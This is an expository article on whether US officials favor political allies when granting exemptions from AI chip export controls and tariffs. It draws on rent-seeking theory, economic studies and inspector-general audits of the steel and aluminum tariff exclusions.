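# Political favoritism in exemptions from AI export controls and compute rules

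## Exemptions, licenses and capture

Export controls are laws that restrict the sale abroad of goods, software and technical knowledge for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Since 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips away from China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Tariffs, which are taxes on imports, work alongside the controls, and since January 2026 one has applied to certain AI chips. All these restrictions have exemptions, which are official decisions that free a firm from a restriction others still face. Because officials often grant exemptions one firm at a time, it is reasonable to ask whether they favor political allies.

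Rule writers can hardly do without exemptions. A chip control usually applies above a compute threshold, a numerical limit on chip performance or training computation. The threshold is easy to check, but it also covers sales nobody wanted to stop, since a server that would help a weapons laboratory would also serve a hospital. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that lawmakers never have the local, changing knowledge that a finely fitted rule needs, so legislatures should mostly leave new technology to the general law of the courts. That advice suits export control poorly, because a lawsuit could not repair the harm done by a foreign army's use of a chip. But lawmakers' limited knowledge does explain why officials write a broad rule and put off the finer judgments until a firm presents the facts of a sale.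 Some of those judgments also rest on intelligence about the buyer, which officials cannot publish in a regulation.

### Four kinds of exemption

A tariff exclusion exempts a specific product from a tariff at a firm's request. Some tariffs also exempt whole categories of use from the start. The 25 percent chip tariff of January 2026 exempts chips for US data centers, repairs, startups and several other domestic purposes, according to *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), by lawyers at Mayer Brown. The Secretary of Commerce may add further exclusions for imports that strengthen the US supply chain.

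An export license is government permission to make a particular sale of a controlled item abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

A standing license exception lets a whole class of sales go ahead without an application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), for example, has long run a "validated end-user" program that allows approved buyers to receive certain goods without individual licenses. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) that BIS removed three Chinese facilities from the program at the end of 2025. A newer example is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November 2026 rule that requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil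 unless the receiving company is headquartered in the United States and meets certain reporting duties.

A waiver lets an official set aside a legal requirement. For example, the No Technology for Terror Act, a 2024 law, allows the executive to waive its requirements in the national interest, but the executive must report the reasons to Congress. The waiver provision appears in the notes just before the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section.

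Discretion is an official's freedom to reach different decisions on the same facts without breaking the rules, and the four kinds differ in where it lies. Officials exercise it case by case when they decide on licenses, whereas with a standing exception almost all of it lies with whoever defines the class.

### One license application, step by step

A US chipmaker that wants to sell AI servers to a Malaysian cloud company has needed a license since 19 November 2026. Congress forbids any fee for submitting or considering an application. *Part 750*, the portion of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) export regulations that governs licensing, gives the government 90 calendar days to decide the case or refer it to the President, starting the day BIS enters the application in its electronic system.

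Within nine days, BIS staff check that the applicant has classified the product correctly, ask for missing papers, and return the application if the sale needs no license. They may approve it themselves or announce that they intend to deny it. Otherwise they refer it to the other departments. The Defense Department looks mainly at national security and regional stability, the Energy Department at nuclear proliferation, and the State Department at a longer list that includes missile technology, terrorism and sanctions.

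Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection, so delay by a skeptical department helps the applicant if BIS favors the sale.

If the departments disagree, the case goes to the interagency Operating Committee, whose chair decides within 14 days of the deadline for recommendations. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, and only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, may make the appeal. That committee votes within 11 days. The head of a dissenting department then has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs and which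 also votes within 11 days. After that, the department head has five days to appeal to the President. The limits for the whole process, starting with the initial nine days, add up to 90 days. Each appeal also requires a more senior person to use time and goodwill on one sale, and most disagreements presumably end well before they reach the President.

When BIS intends to deny a license, it sends the applicant a letter giving the legal basis, as much of the reasoning as security allows, and any changes that might lead to approval. The firm has 20 days to reply. If BIS does not change its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the firm then has another 45 days to appeal within the Commerce Department. Nobody outside the government has a comparable way to contest an approval, so other departments are the only check on licenses that BIS grants too readily.

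BIS reports an average processing time of 62 days in 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 exporters in early 2026, and 56 percent put their average wait above 180 days, according to its *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. The survey reached firms through trade associations with a stake in the matter, and about two-thirds of the respondents were semiconductor companies, so it cannot represent all 30,500 applications. The two figures can both be right because the 90-day clock also stops while an applicant answers questions or officials check a buyer abroad.

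Reports that officials depart from the written licensing sequence raise a more serious concern about favoritism. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a 2026 Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics, relies on anonymous sources. Several of them said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, insists on being able to review and veto nearly every license, though the regulations give his post a defined role only in appeals. They also said he tells companies that complain of delay to just call. A person familiar with the bureau's operations disputed other parts of the story, including its account of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's involvement, but acknowledged that the administration has exercised more control over the bureau's work.

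The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, offers firmer evidence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that Defense Department officials identified seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee agreed to them. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five and said the conditions were redundant or did not apply to the transaction, which may well be true. The Defense officials learned of the removals only when they looked up old cases as precedents for new ones.

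### Presumption of denial and case-by-case review

The same steps can produce very different results depending on the standard reviewers apply. Under a presumption of denial, BIS announces that it will normally refuse a given kind of application, and the applicant must show why its sale deserves different treatment. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application with no presumption either way. In January 2026, BIS moved certain AI chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

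Licensing decisions are easier to audit when approvals are rare, because each approval needs explaining. BIS reports that from April to December 2025 it granted only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. An auditor can read 16 files in a week and ask what was special about each. Once officials expect to approve some applications and refuse others, no single approval stands out, and the auditor has to compare many cases to find anything wrong.

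### Secrecy, courts and public comment

The general public cannot make that comparison. ECRA's confidentiality clause, in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, requires BIS to withhold license applications, the licenses themselves, its decisions and related information unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that release is in the national interest. BIS is still subject to the Freedom of Information Act, but a request for license files will almost certainly fail. In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Commerce's refusal to release licensing data under a similar clause in an earlier law.

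The Secretary's power to release information allows selective disclosure. In its 2025 annual report, BIS says that most of the more than 2,100 Entity List licenses granted under President Biden were for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei. It doesn't name the companies involved in the 16 granted under President Trump, saying only that those licenses were for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries.

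Congress can see much more than the public. The chair or ranking minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can demand any licensing information, and GAO has access too. The committee may not publish what firms submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. In August 2025, the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) added a yearly report to two committees, listing the applicant, item, end user, estimated value and decision for each application. The report covers only buyers that are both in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and on the Entity List or a similar list of military end users. It therefore omits licenses for unlisted Chinese companies, and the public may see only its aggregate statistics.

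The courts offer little more protection against favoritism. The U.S. Code exempts functions under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies must act, with exceptions for certain penalty proceedings. The exemption covers the part of the act that lets people challenge an agency's decision in court as arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. A firm can still argue that a refusal violated the Constitution, but it cannot bring the ordinary claim that BIS treated it differently from a similar applicant for no good reason. Congress had already exempted Commerce's actions under the 1979 export law from the same kind of review, as the National Academies noted.

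The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also generally has no duty to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cited this exemption in November 2026, when BIS prolonged the suspension of a rule on subsidiaries of listed companies without taking comments first. The new chip rule for Malaysia and its neighbors took effect on publication, with a 60-day comment period to follow. According to GAO, ECRA does require notice and comment for one class of controls, those on "emerging and foundational" technologies.

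In the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* section, Congress recorded only its "sense" that licensing should be consistent with the executive order behind the 90-day sequence, so CSIS overstates the matter when it describes ECRA as having codified that order. The binding text provides for decisions "with the participation of appropriate Federal agencies, as appropriate." The nine-day and 30-day periods and the successive committees therefore rest on an order and a regulation that the executive can rewrite without public comment, though the President must notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations.

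### Capture, and a test for favoritism

Capture is the consistent steering of public decisions toward the interests of a firm or group and away from their stated purpose. Dickinson traces the idea to the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Another economist, Mancur Olson, had earlier argued that this happens because a policy's gains go to a few firms that will fight for them, while its costs fall on a public too scattered to resist. Stigler's description fits export controls poorly, since chipmakers have little reason to seek a rule that cuts them off from customers. It fits exemptions much better, because a firm that lost the argument over the rule can still win an exemption, and it gains most if its competitors do not.

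Capture can come about through a quid pro quo, in which a firm gives officials something they want, such as a donation, a well-timed investment announcement or public praise, and gets an exemption in return. The CSIS survey found a milder practice. Several firms had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn where their applications stood. These firms were paying for access, and nothing in the survey shows that they bought decisions.

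Capture can also come from dependence on the firm's information. BIS relies on what applicants tell it when it issues licenses, and a license obtained by a false statement is void, but someone has to notice that the statement is false. GAO counted 24,782 applications processed in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, while positions in the BIS division that reviews them went from 217 in 2013 to 218 in 2024. An overstretched reviewer with no independent source on chip performance or foreign demand will tend to accept the applicant's account. A firm can properly change a decision by supplying good information, but there is a problem when only one side supplies information and nobody can check it.

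The remaining route is a shared outlook. Officials who spend their careers among the firms they regulate, and perhaps expect to work for them, can come to equate the industry's sales with the country's interest. BIS's mission makes that easy because, according to GAO, it includes promoting US technological leadership as well as protecting security. An official who approves a large sale on those grounds may be both sincere and right.

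Motives are hard to observe, so a usable test has to look at decisions. A decision shows favoritism when political support explains it after accounting for the stated criteria. Suppose donors to the governing party win 80 percent of their applications and other firms win 60 percent. That gap alone doesn't prove favoritism, because donors may be larger, more experienced and better at documenting their customers. If donors still do better than other firms with equally strong applications, political support explains part of the gap. A single approval will rarely meet the test unless a document or a witness shows why the official granted it.

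This gives three grades of evidence, which public argument tends to conflate. Favoritism is proven when the test is met. It is alleged when someone with apparent knowledge says that a decision was made in return for support. Everything else is opportunity, and the evidence so far puts the licensing system in that category. An Under Secretary who can block any license by hand and invites companies to call has an opportunity for favoritism, whether or not favoritism has ever influenced a case. Secrecy widens the opportunity and also keeps outsiders from applying the test, because they can't see the applications or the refusals.

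This test catches exchanges of favors much better than the other two routes, because a reviewer who believes a firm's bad numbers, or shares its view of the world, can still apply the stated criteria faithfully. It also misses favoritism written into the criteria themselves. The chip tariff exempts US data centers, but Mayer Brown points out that the definition covers only facilities with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, which excludes small operators. There may be a sound reason for that threshold, but finding out requires asking who proposed it and what evidence they offered, which a comparison of individual decisions can't show.

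## What an exemption is worth and what firms will spend to get it

How hard firms seek favoritism depends largely on how much an exemption would earn them, which officials can estimate before anyone applies. Economists use "rent" to mean the extra profit a firm earns because it holds a permission that others lack. The rent from an export license is roughly the number of units times the extra profit on each. For example, if a hypothetical license covered 100,000 AI chips and each earned the seller $10,000 more than it could without the license, the rent would be $1 billion.

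A license is worth only the extra profit it brings. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and a buyer in the restricted country would pay $30,000 for it. The seller makes a $20,000 profit, but if a customer at home would have paid $20,000 for the same chip, the license adds only $10,000. During a shortage, when firms can sell every chip elsewhere, a license can be worth much less than the sales figure suggests. It is worth far more to a firm with chips that nobody else wants. A license is also worth less if rivals get the same one, since they will undercut each other, and more the longer it lasts.

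### A contest for a billion-dollar license

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a model of how much firms would spend to win a prize such as an exemption. Each firm chooses how much to spend, and none gets its money back. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a firm that spends $30 million while its rivals together spend $70 million has a 30 percent chance.

Suppose two chipmakers want the billion-dollar license and only one can have it. If the first plans to spend $10 million, the second does best by spending $90 million, which buys a 90 percent chance. The first should then raise its own spending to $210 million, and the second should go to about $248 million. They settle at $250 million each, where another $10 million would raise a firm's chance by slightly less than one percentage point, worth $9.8 million, so neither gains by spending more. Together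 they spend $500 million, and each has the same 50 percent chance that a coin toss would have given it for free.

The general result takes a little algebra. A firm that spends x while its rivals together spend X expects to gain Vx/(x + X) − x, where V is the value of the prize. An extra dollar pays for itself until VX/(x + X)² falls to 1. If all n firms are alike, X equals (n − 1)x, so each firm spends V(n − 1)/n² and all of them together spend V(n − 1)/n. For the billion-dollar license:

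| Competing firms | Each firm spends | All firms spend | Each firm's expected profit after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 million | $500 million | $250 million |
| 5 | $160 million | $800 million | $40 million |
| 10 | $90 million | $900 million | $10 million |

As more firms compete, each spends less, but their total spending rises toward the full value of the prize. The total is the same if the government divides the 100,000 chips among the applicants in proportion to their spending, as long as every dollar of rent is worth the same to whoever gets it. *Rent dissipation in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2020) analyzes this case.

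Real officials also consider the merits, and a more general form of the contest accounts for that crudely by raising each firm's spending to a power, r, before working out the shares. When r is 1, the result is the table above. When r is close to zero, a firm that spends ten times as much as its rival has only a slightly better chance. If the firms are identical and r is not much above 1, total spending is r times the earlier figure, so with an r of 0.1 the five firms spend $80 million instead of $800 million. The people who design an exemption process have little control over V, which depends on the market and on how strict the underlying restriction is, but they have a good deal of control over r.

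The formula also gives zero spending for a single applicant, which can't be right for an export license, because a lone applicant still has to overcome officials who would rather refuse. A rough correction is to treat the case for refusal as if it were a rival that spends a fixed amount. If that amount is $10 million, the lone applicant is in the same position as the second chipmaker above and spends $90 million.

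### What firms compete with

Tullock's model does not specify what firms spend their money on. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), the economist Anne Krueger showed that the way firms competed for import licenses depended on how governments allocated them. Where a government allotted licenses for factory inputs in proportion to plant capacity, firms had a reason to build capacity they did not need. Where it divided licenses for consumer goods among all the importers who applied, too many small importers stayed in business. Where officials had discretion, firms traveled to the capital or moved there, and some bribed officials, hired their relatives, or hired the officials themselves after they retired.

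An official can use this reasoning before adopting a policy. If a licensing policy gives weight to promises of domestic investment, for example, applicants will make generous promises, and some of the resulting factories may make no commercial sense.

Krueger then estimated total rents in India in 1964 at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income, with import licenses making up about 70 percent of that. An Indian government committee had reported that licenses were worth 100 to 500 percent of their face value, but she cautiously assumed 75 percent. For Turkey in 1968, she compared the landed cost of a sample of imports with their wholesale prices, allowed wholesalers a 50 percent markup, and attributed the rest of the gap to the license. By this method, she estimated rents from import licenses at about 15 percent of gross national product.

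Krueger estimated the value of the rents and did not measure spending, though these figures are often read as the amount firms wasted. She thought it "difficult, if not impossible" to measure how competitive the pursuit of licenses was, so she inferred the waste from a theoretical argument. People leave farming to seek import licenses until the average earnings of importers and would-be importers fall to the farm wage. At that point, the value of the labor of those who fail to get licenses equals the rents. This conclusion matches Tullock's contest with a very large number of firms, and it depends on anyone being able to compete for licenses. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, so a contest for chip licenses would probably waste a smaller share of the prize.

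Krueger also noticed that a government plainly favors one group if it limits who may compete for licenses. Letting everyone compete looks fairer but draws more resources into the competition. Selling the licenses avoids this trade-off in principle, because the money firms spend then goes to the treasury.

### Why a restriction can be worth more than a subsidy

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler examined why the US oil industry had obtained quotas on imported oil rather than cash from the government. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, and he reckoned that the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He argued that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new company that entered the business, whereas quotas went to existing refiners.

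A firm with the only license keeps the gain from its exemption, whereas competition would pass much of the gain from a general repeal on to buyers. One would therefore expect some firms to lobby for a strict rule with flexible licensing rather than a loose rule, at least if they think they are good at getting licenses.

Political allocation can favor small firms over large ones. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms had more political influence than their output would suggest. Interested parties can also shape technical limits. In the early 1930s, when railroads were fighting competition from trucks, Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station and 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Trucks serving only one station could not compete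 with the railroads for freight between stations, so the lower limit applied to the trucks that could.

According to a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, Stigler overreached most notably in claiming that industries generally acquire regulation. The narrower argument about exclusivity requires only that a government can limit who benefits.

### What politicians ask in return

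Tullock, Krueger and Stigler concentrate on the firms. *Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman 1994) adds a politician who sets a price. In its model, interest groups offer contributions in return for trade policies, and the politician cares about both total contributions and voters' welfare. A lone firm therefore has to pay only enough to make up for the public welfare the politician gives up. Suppose the billion-dollar license would leave the country a net $20 million worse off, and the politician values a dollar of public welfare as much as three dollars of contributions. The firm can then get the license for a little over $60 million and keep the other $940 million. The price depends on the harm to the public and can be a small fraction of what the license is worth. A rival that would lose from the license can push the price up by making its own offer.

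Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, tested the model of the same name against US trade protection in 1983. The pattern of protection broadly matched the model's predictions, but the government put many times more weight on welfare than on contributions. On that estimate, a contribution could buy only favors that did little harm. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013), in *Protection for Free*, point out a weakness in the test. The model depends on separating politically organized industries from unorganized ones, but every industry in the data made contributions, so researchers had to classify them by rules of thumb. The industries they classed as unorganized turned out to receive protection too, contrary to the model's prediction. Gawande, Pinto and Pinto (2026), in *District Heterogeneity, Legislative Bargaining, and Trade Policy*, add that models of this kind largely leave out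 the interests of congressional districts.

In all of this work the firm makes the first move, but Fred McChesney, a law professor, argued that politicians often do, by threatening a firm's existing profits and accepting payment to leave them alone. He called this rent extraction. *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power* (Sidak 1998), a review of McChesney's book *Money for Nothing*, describes his main test, which used the Clinton administration's plan to regulate drug prices. Drug companies' shares fell while the plan was under consideration and did not recover after Democrats dropped health legislation in September 1994, or after Republicans won that November's elections. McChesney concluded that the companies had paid to be left alone. The share prices are consistent with that, but they do not show any payment, and investors may have expected price controls to return eventually.

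Sidak doubts that firms must pay, because they can often refuse and go to court, and a threat is worth less if a judge might strike it down. His example is telephone companies that got a federal appeals court to throw out pricing rules they considered confiscatory. Chipmakers have much less of this protection because courts can rarely review export control decisions, so rent extraction should be easier in export control than in most other regulation.

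Estimates of lobbying pressure should therefore count the business that a new rule takes away as well as any new business an exemption would bring. A firm that already sells 100,000 chips a year to a country has as much reason to fight for a license as a firm that hopes to start. McChesney wondered why Congress never settled some disputes, such as the one over product-liability law, while both sides kept paying. Sidak suggests that a final settlement would end the demand for lobbyists and cut off the politicians' fundraising. A license that a firm must renew every year likewise reopens the contest every year.

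### Evidence from tariff suspensions

The most detailed evidence on what works in such contests comes from a US tariff program. A firm that imports an ingredient or a machine part can ask a member of Congress to sponsor a bill suspending the tariff on it, usually for two or three years. The bills cover very specific products, such as press machines for molding large off-road tires in one bill for the tire company Michelin. The US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, surveys domestic producers for objections. Congressional committees choose which bills go into a package that Congress passes by unanimous consent.

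Ludema and colleagues collected every such bill from 1999 to 2006, more than 1,400 of them, worth about $1.6 billion in tariff revenue, and matched the firms on both sides to their lobbying reports. When nobody objected, 90 percent of the bills succeeded. The rate fell to 26 percent when firms objected but did not lobby on related issues, and to 10 percent when they did both. Lobbying by the firm that made the request mattered less, with success rates of 80 percent for firms that lobbied and 75 percent for those that did not.

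Raw success rates could mislead, since firms may not bother to object to a bill that is sure to pass. Ludema and colleagues therefore looked for differences in firms' reluctance to object that were unrelated to the bill's merits, such as whether a firm had its own requests before Congress and so had reason not to make enemies. Objections still had an effect after this adjustment, and lobbying by either side also changed the odds in the expected direction. In their preferred estimate, one objection lowered the chance of success about nine times as much as the requesting firm raised it by starting to lobby at the lowest level of spending in the data.

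They interpret the strength of objections made without any spending as evidence that firms were giving legislators information. A firm that spends nothing has nothing to offer in exchange for a favor, but it can tell legislators that jobs or profits in their districts are at risk. Their results held when they also counted campaign contributions and lobbying in earlier and later years. They could not tell whether the lobbying money itself worked through information or favors, because both would look the same in the data.

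In *Information and Legislative Bargaining* (2018), the published version of this work, Ludema and colleagues conclude that an additional objector has a larger effect than lobbying by either side, which does not imply that lobbying has no effect. Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024) misdescribe the work in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* when they list it among studies in which lobbying has little or no effect on policy.

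These results may not apply to export licenses, because competitors have a cheap and effective way to oppose tariff suspensions that they lack for chip licenses. Congress passes the suspensions as a package by unanimous consent, so an objector needs to persuade only one legislator to make trouble, while a licensing official can ignore a complaint. More importantly, license applications are secret, so competitors have no chance to object.

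Competitors' objections are an imperfect check on exemptions. The model can explain how few firms objected only if an objection costs about $31,000, far more than the trouble of answering a survey. Ludema and colleagues suggest that firms had a tacit agreement not to oppose each other's requests. If so, an exemption could do harm even if no competitor objects.

### Evidence from bank rescues and government contracts

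The same question arises when governments hand out money. In a 2012 study of the US bank rescue after the 2008 financial crisis, Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura compared firms that received federal capital with firms that applied and did not. Politically connected applicants were more likely to receive capital than similar applicants without connections. The government's investments in connected firms then did worse than its other investments. This is evidence against the idea that connections merely help officials learn which applicants are sound, since better information should have led to better investments.

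Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So studied how federal contracts shifted after the 1994 elections, when Republicans took both houses of Congress from the Democrats. Companies with directors connected to the Republicans won more contracts, while those with directors connected to the Democrats won fewer. Because party control changed suddenly while the companies stayed much the same, their size and management quality are unlikely to explain the shift. The study doesn't establish whether officials were returning favors or were simply more willing to listen to people they knew.

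A more extreme case comes from South Korea. According to Fotak and colleagues, the economist David Schoenherr found that a newly elected president appointed members of his own networks to run state-owned companies, which then awarded contracts to other members on terms that made no commercial sense. Schoenherr estimated the cost at 0.41 percent of South Korea's GDP. Because the favoritism worked through appointments, a check on individual contracts would have had to look at who appointed the people signing them.

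### The puzzle of low spending

Interest groups spend far less on political influence than Tullock's model predicts. Ludema and colleagues report that between 1999 and 2006 these groups spent an average of $4.2 billion per two-year election cycle on lobbying and political action committee contributions across all federal issues, with close to 90 percent going to lobbying. In the model, ten firms would spend $900 million competing for one hypothetical chip license, so five such licenses would exceed that total. Actual exemptions can also be valuable. Fotak and colleagues estimate that approval of a single exclusion from the tariffs on Chinese goods added about $51 million to the median applicant's market value. Economists call the gap between large prizes and modest spending the Tullock paradox.

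Part of the answer may be that rivals are rarely equal. If one firm would earn $1 billion from a license and its only rival $100 million, the model predicts total spending of about $91 million, because the weaker firm has little reason to spend and the stronger one doesn't need to spend much. The stronger firm wins 91 percent of the time. This seems to describe a chip market with one dominant supplier well. Dickson and colleagues list other explanations, including risk aversion and uncertainty about how many rivals there are.

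Their own explanation is that each additional dollar of rent matters less to the winner. In one version of their model, a prize four times as large attracts only twice the total spending, so firms spend a smaller share of the rent when the rent is larger. This fits laboratory experiments in which people competing for small sums typically spend more than the standard theory predicts, by about 30 percent in one study of divided prizes. The explanation is less convincing for a listed company, whose shareholders presumably value the second $500 million about as much as the first.

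Free riding could also keep spending down. When a tariff protects a whole industry, each firm would like the others to pay for the lobbying. *Rent Seeking*, a survey of the social losses from such contests, attributes the smaller losses in rich democracies partly to groups usually seeking benefits that all their members share. But the holder of an export license gets the whole benefit, so anyone running a licensing system should expect more spending per dollar of rent than in an ordinary fight over tariffs.

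Fotak and colleagues propose that firms limit their political spending because it is risky. If officials punish companies that supported the other party, a contribution can hurt a firm as well as help it, and nobody knows for certain who will win the next election. This might also explain why many firms give to both parties.

Some spending may not show up in the totals. Federal law limits what a political action committee may give a candidate, but a company can also offer a job to a former official or build a plant in a politically useful district. Sidak adds that lobbyists and lawyers also make contributions. One lobbyist for a foreign company, which could not legally contribute, told Sidak that he was personally among one senator's biggest fundraisers.

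The remaining explanations concern the officials. Firms may spend little because officials mostly follow the stated criteria and money would not change their decisions. Or favors may be cheap, as in the example from Grossman and Helpman's model, where a firm pays $60 million for a license worth $1 billion. Both explanations would produce the same modest lobbying reports, although the first is reassuring and the second is alarming.

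## How steel and aluminum tariff exclusions were decided

Export license files are secret, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides on the licenses, has also run a large exemption program mostly in public. In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on many steel imports and 10 percent on many aluminum imports under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. His proclamations allowed the Commerce Department to exclude products that US producers could not supply, and Commerce gave BIS the job. Outsiders could read the requests, objections and decisions and check them for favoritism.

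The President gave Commerce ten days to issue exclusion procedures, according to *Troubling Relief*, a Mercatus Center policy brief critical of the tariffs. Officials expected about 4,500 requests in the first year but received more than 38,000 within five months.

### From request to decision

Any firm that used steel or aluminum in its US business could ask for an exclusion. It had to file a separate request for each product, and Commerce treated items that differed by a few centimeters as different products. The firm stated the quantity it wanted, the country of origin, and the product's dimensions and chemical composition. US Customs and Border Protection compared this description with the tariff code on the form, and BIS staff looked for missing information. If either found an error, BIS rejected the request and the firm had to file a new one.

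BIS posted each accepted request online, at first on the government's general comment site and from June 2019 on a dedicated site. US producers then had 30 days to object by stating that they could make the product or a suitable substitute. From September 2018, the requesting firm could rebut the objection, and the objector could then reply once.

A request that drew no objection went straight to BIS for a decision. Contested requests went first to the International Trade Administration (ITA), another part of Commerce. Its staff assessed whether a US producer could supply enough of the product, at satisfactory quality, within eight weeks. ITA then recommended approval or denial, and BIS usually agreed. An exclusion normally lasted a year or until the firm had imported the amount it asked for.

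According to GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020), Commerce relied entirely on the two sides' written statements and did not verify them. Officials told GAO it would be inappropriate to tell a firm how much steel it needed or how much a producer could supply. Making a false statement was a crime, but in practice each side's claims were checked mainly by the other side.

### What an objection did

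GAO counted 106,155 exclusion requests filed from March 2018 and followed them to November 2019. BIS rejected 19,261 for errors, and firms withdrew another 1,059. Officials approved two-thirds of the roughly 86,000 they accepted for review. About 9,400 of the 86,000 were still awaiting a decision, so the approval rate among decided requests was about 74 percent.

About half of the denials had nothing to do with whether a US producer could supply the product. BIS issued them solely for technical errors such as a wrong tariff code, partly because Customs spent several months checking codes at the end of the process instead of the beginning. For the rest, an objection made a great difference:

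| Requests decided by November 2019 | Approved | Denied | Share denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, with an objection | 2,533 | 11,329 | 82% |
| Steel, no objection | 46,244 | 7,404 | 14% |
| Aluminum, with an objection | 531 | 478 | 47% |
| Aluminum, no objection | 7,311 | 582 | 7% |

An objection should count in the decision, because it is evidence that a US producer can supply the product. Commerce later told auditors that objections represented a success for the tariff. We therefore can't tell from these rates whether officials weighed the objections carefully or deferred to them.

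GAO found that BIS denied 222 requests even though every objector had said it would need more than the eight weeks the rule allowed. In 6,548 other denials, an objector had said it might need longer. Officials explained that they sometimes accepted a US producer that needed more than eight weeks if the import would take even longer, and that they did not use some of the answers GAO had counted. That may be a sensible way to apply the rule, but a firm could not have predicted it from the published standard.

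A few producers filed a large share of the objections. Ninety-five companies opposed steel requests, and five of them filed 49 percent of the objections. In aluminum, five of 23 companies filed 87 percent. This fits Olson's argument about concentrated interests, since a large mill gains from the tariff on thousands of products and can afford staff to watch the website.

Objections also delayed decisions. Contested cases that BIS had decided by June 2019 took an average of 270 days from posting, compared with a target of 106. The importer paid the tariff in the meantime and could claim a refund only if it won.

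### Off-record contact

In 2019, before finishing its audit, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General sent Secretary Wilbur Ross an alert titled *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence*. The auditors had examined more than 100 meetings and phone calls between officials and interested parties from March 2018 to March 2019. None had an official record of the subjects discussed. Some of the parties had planned to discuss pending requests, but without notes the auditors could not tell whether they did or whether it affected a decision.

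The alert also described two ways BIS favored objectors. BIS had reconsidered several approvals after an objector asked it to, although the rules provided no appeal and the cases contained no procedural errors. The auditors found no evidence that BIS reversed any of the approvals. BIS also changed an internal criterion for checking request forms within days of hearing from an objector. The auditors expected the change to cause more rejections, and they found no sign that importers knew about the conversation or had a chance to comment.

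The objector may have pointed out a real flaw in the form. The auditors described an appearance of improper influence but did not allege that anyone gave officials something in return. So the alert is good evidence of unequal access, but it does not prove political favoritism.

The inspector general proposed that BIS treat posted decisions as final or create a proper appeal, set up a formal procedure for changing criteria, and document every discussion with interested parties. In November 2019, BIS adopted a policy requiring staff to record and publish any communication about the merits of a request and to direct firms to a general mailbox. The auditors did not check whether staff complied.

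### Denials without reasons

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's finished audit, *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), examined 100 cases drawn at random from 9,282 contested requests, plus 15 in which ITA had consulted technical experts. In 47 of the 115, ITA had recommended denial although the objector's information was missing or incomplete. In 41, the objector had given no information on its plant's capacity or how much of it was in use. BIS had told the public in 2018 that it would consider capacity, but ITA officials said they relied on the objector's word that it could make the product in time.

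Some individual cases are hard to defend. One importer requested an exclusion for tinplate, the coated steel used for food cans, and showed that it was still testing the objector's product. ITA recommended denial anyway, and the importer said it paid more than $40 million in tariffs. Another importer requested an exclusion for seamless pipe. Two ITA experts concluded that the objector's welded pipe was not a substitute, but ITA recommended denial, and its officials could not explain why.

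In 67 of the 115 cases, ITA had not recorded how it decided that US supply was sufficient. The deputy assistant secretary who approved its recommendations could also change what staff had proposed without documenting why. BIS tracked decisions in spreadsheets that anyone with access could alter undetected, though the auditors found no evidence that anyone had.

The auditors also reported detecting no fraud, illegal acts or abuse. That is some evidence against misconduct, but an audit can detect less when the reasons for decisions are missing. The file would look the same whether an official sided with an objector as a favor or misread the form.

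Confidentiality caused a similar problem for importers. In 66 cases, objectors said they had relevant confidential information but gave no public summary of it, and BIS denied all 66 exclusion requests. The importer had one chance to rebut the objection and could not see the confidential information.

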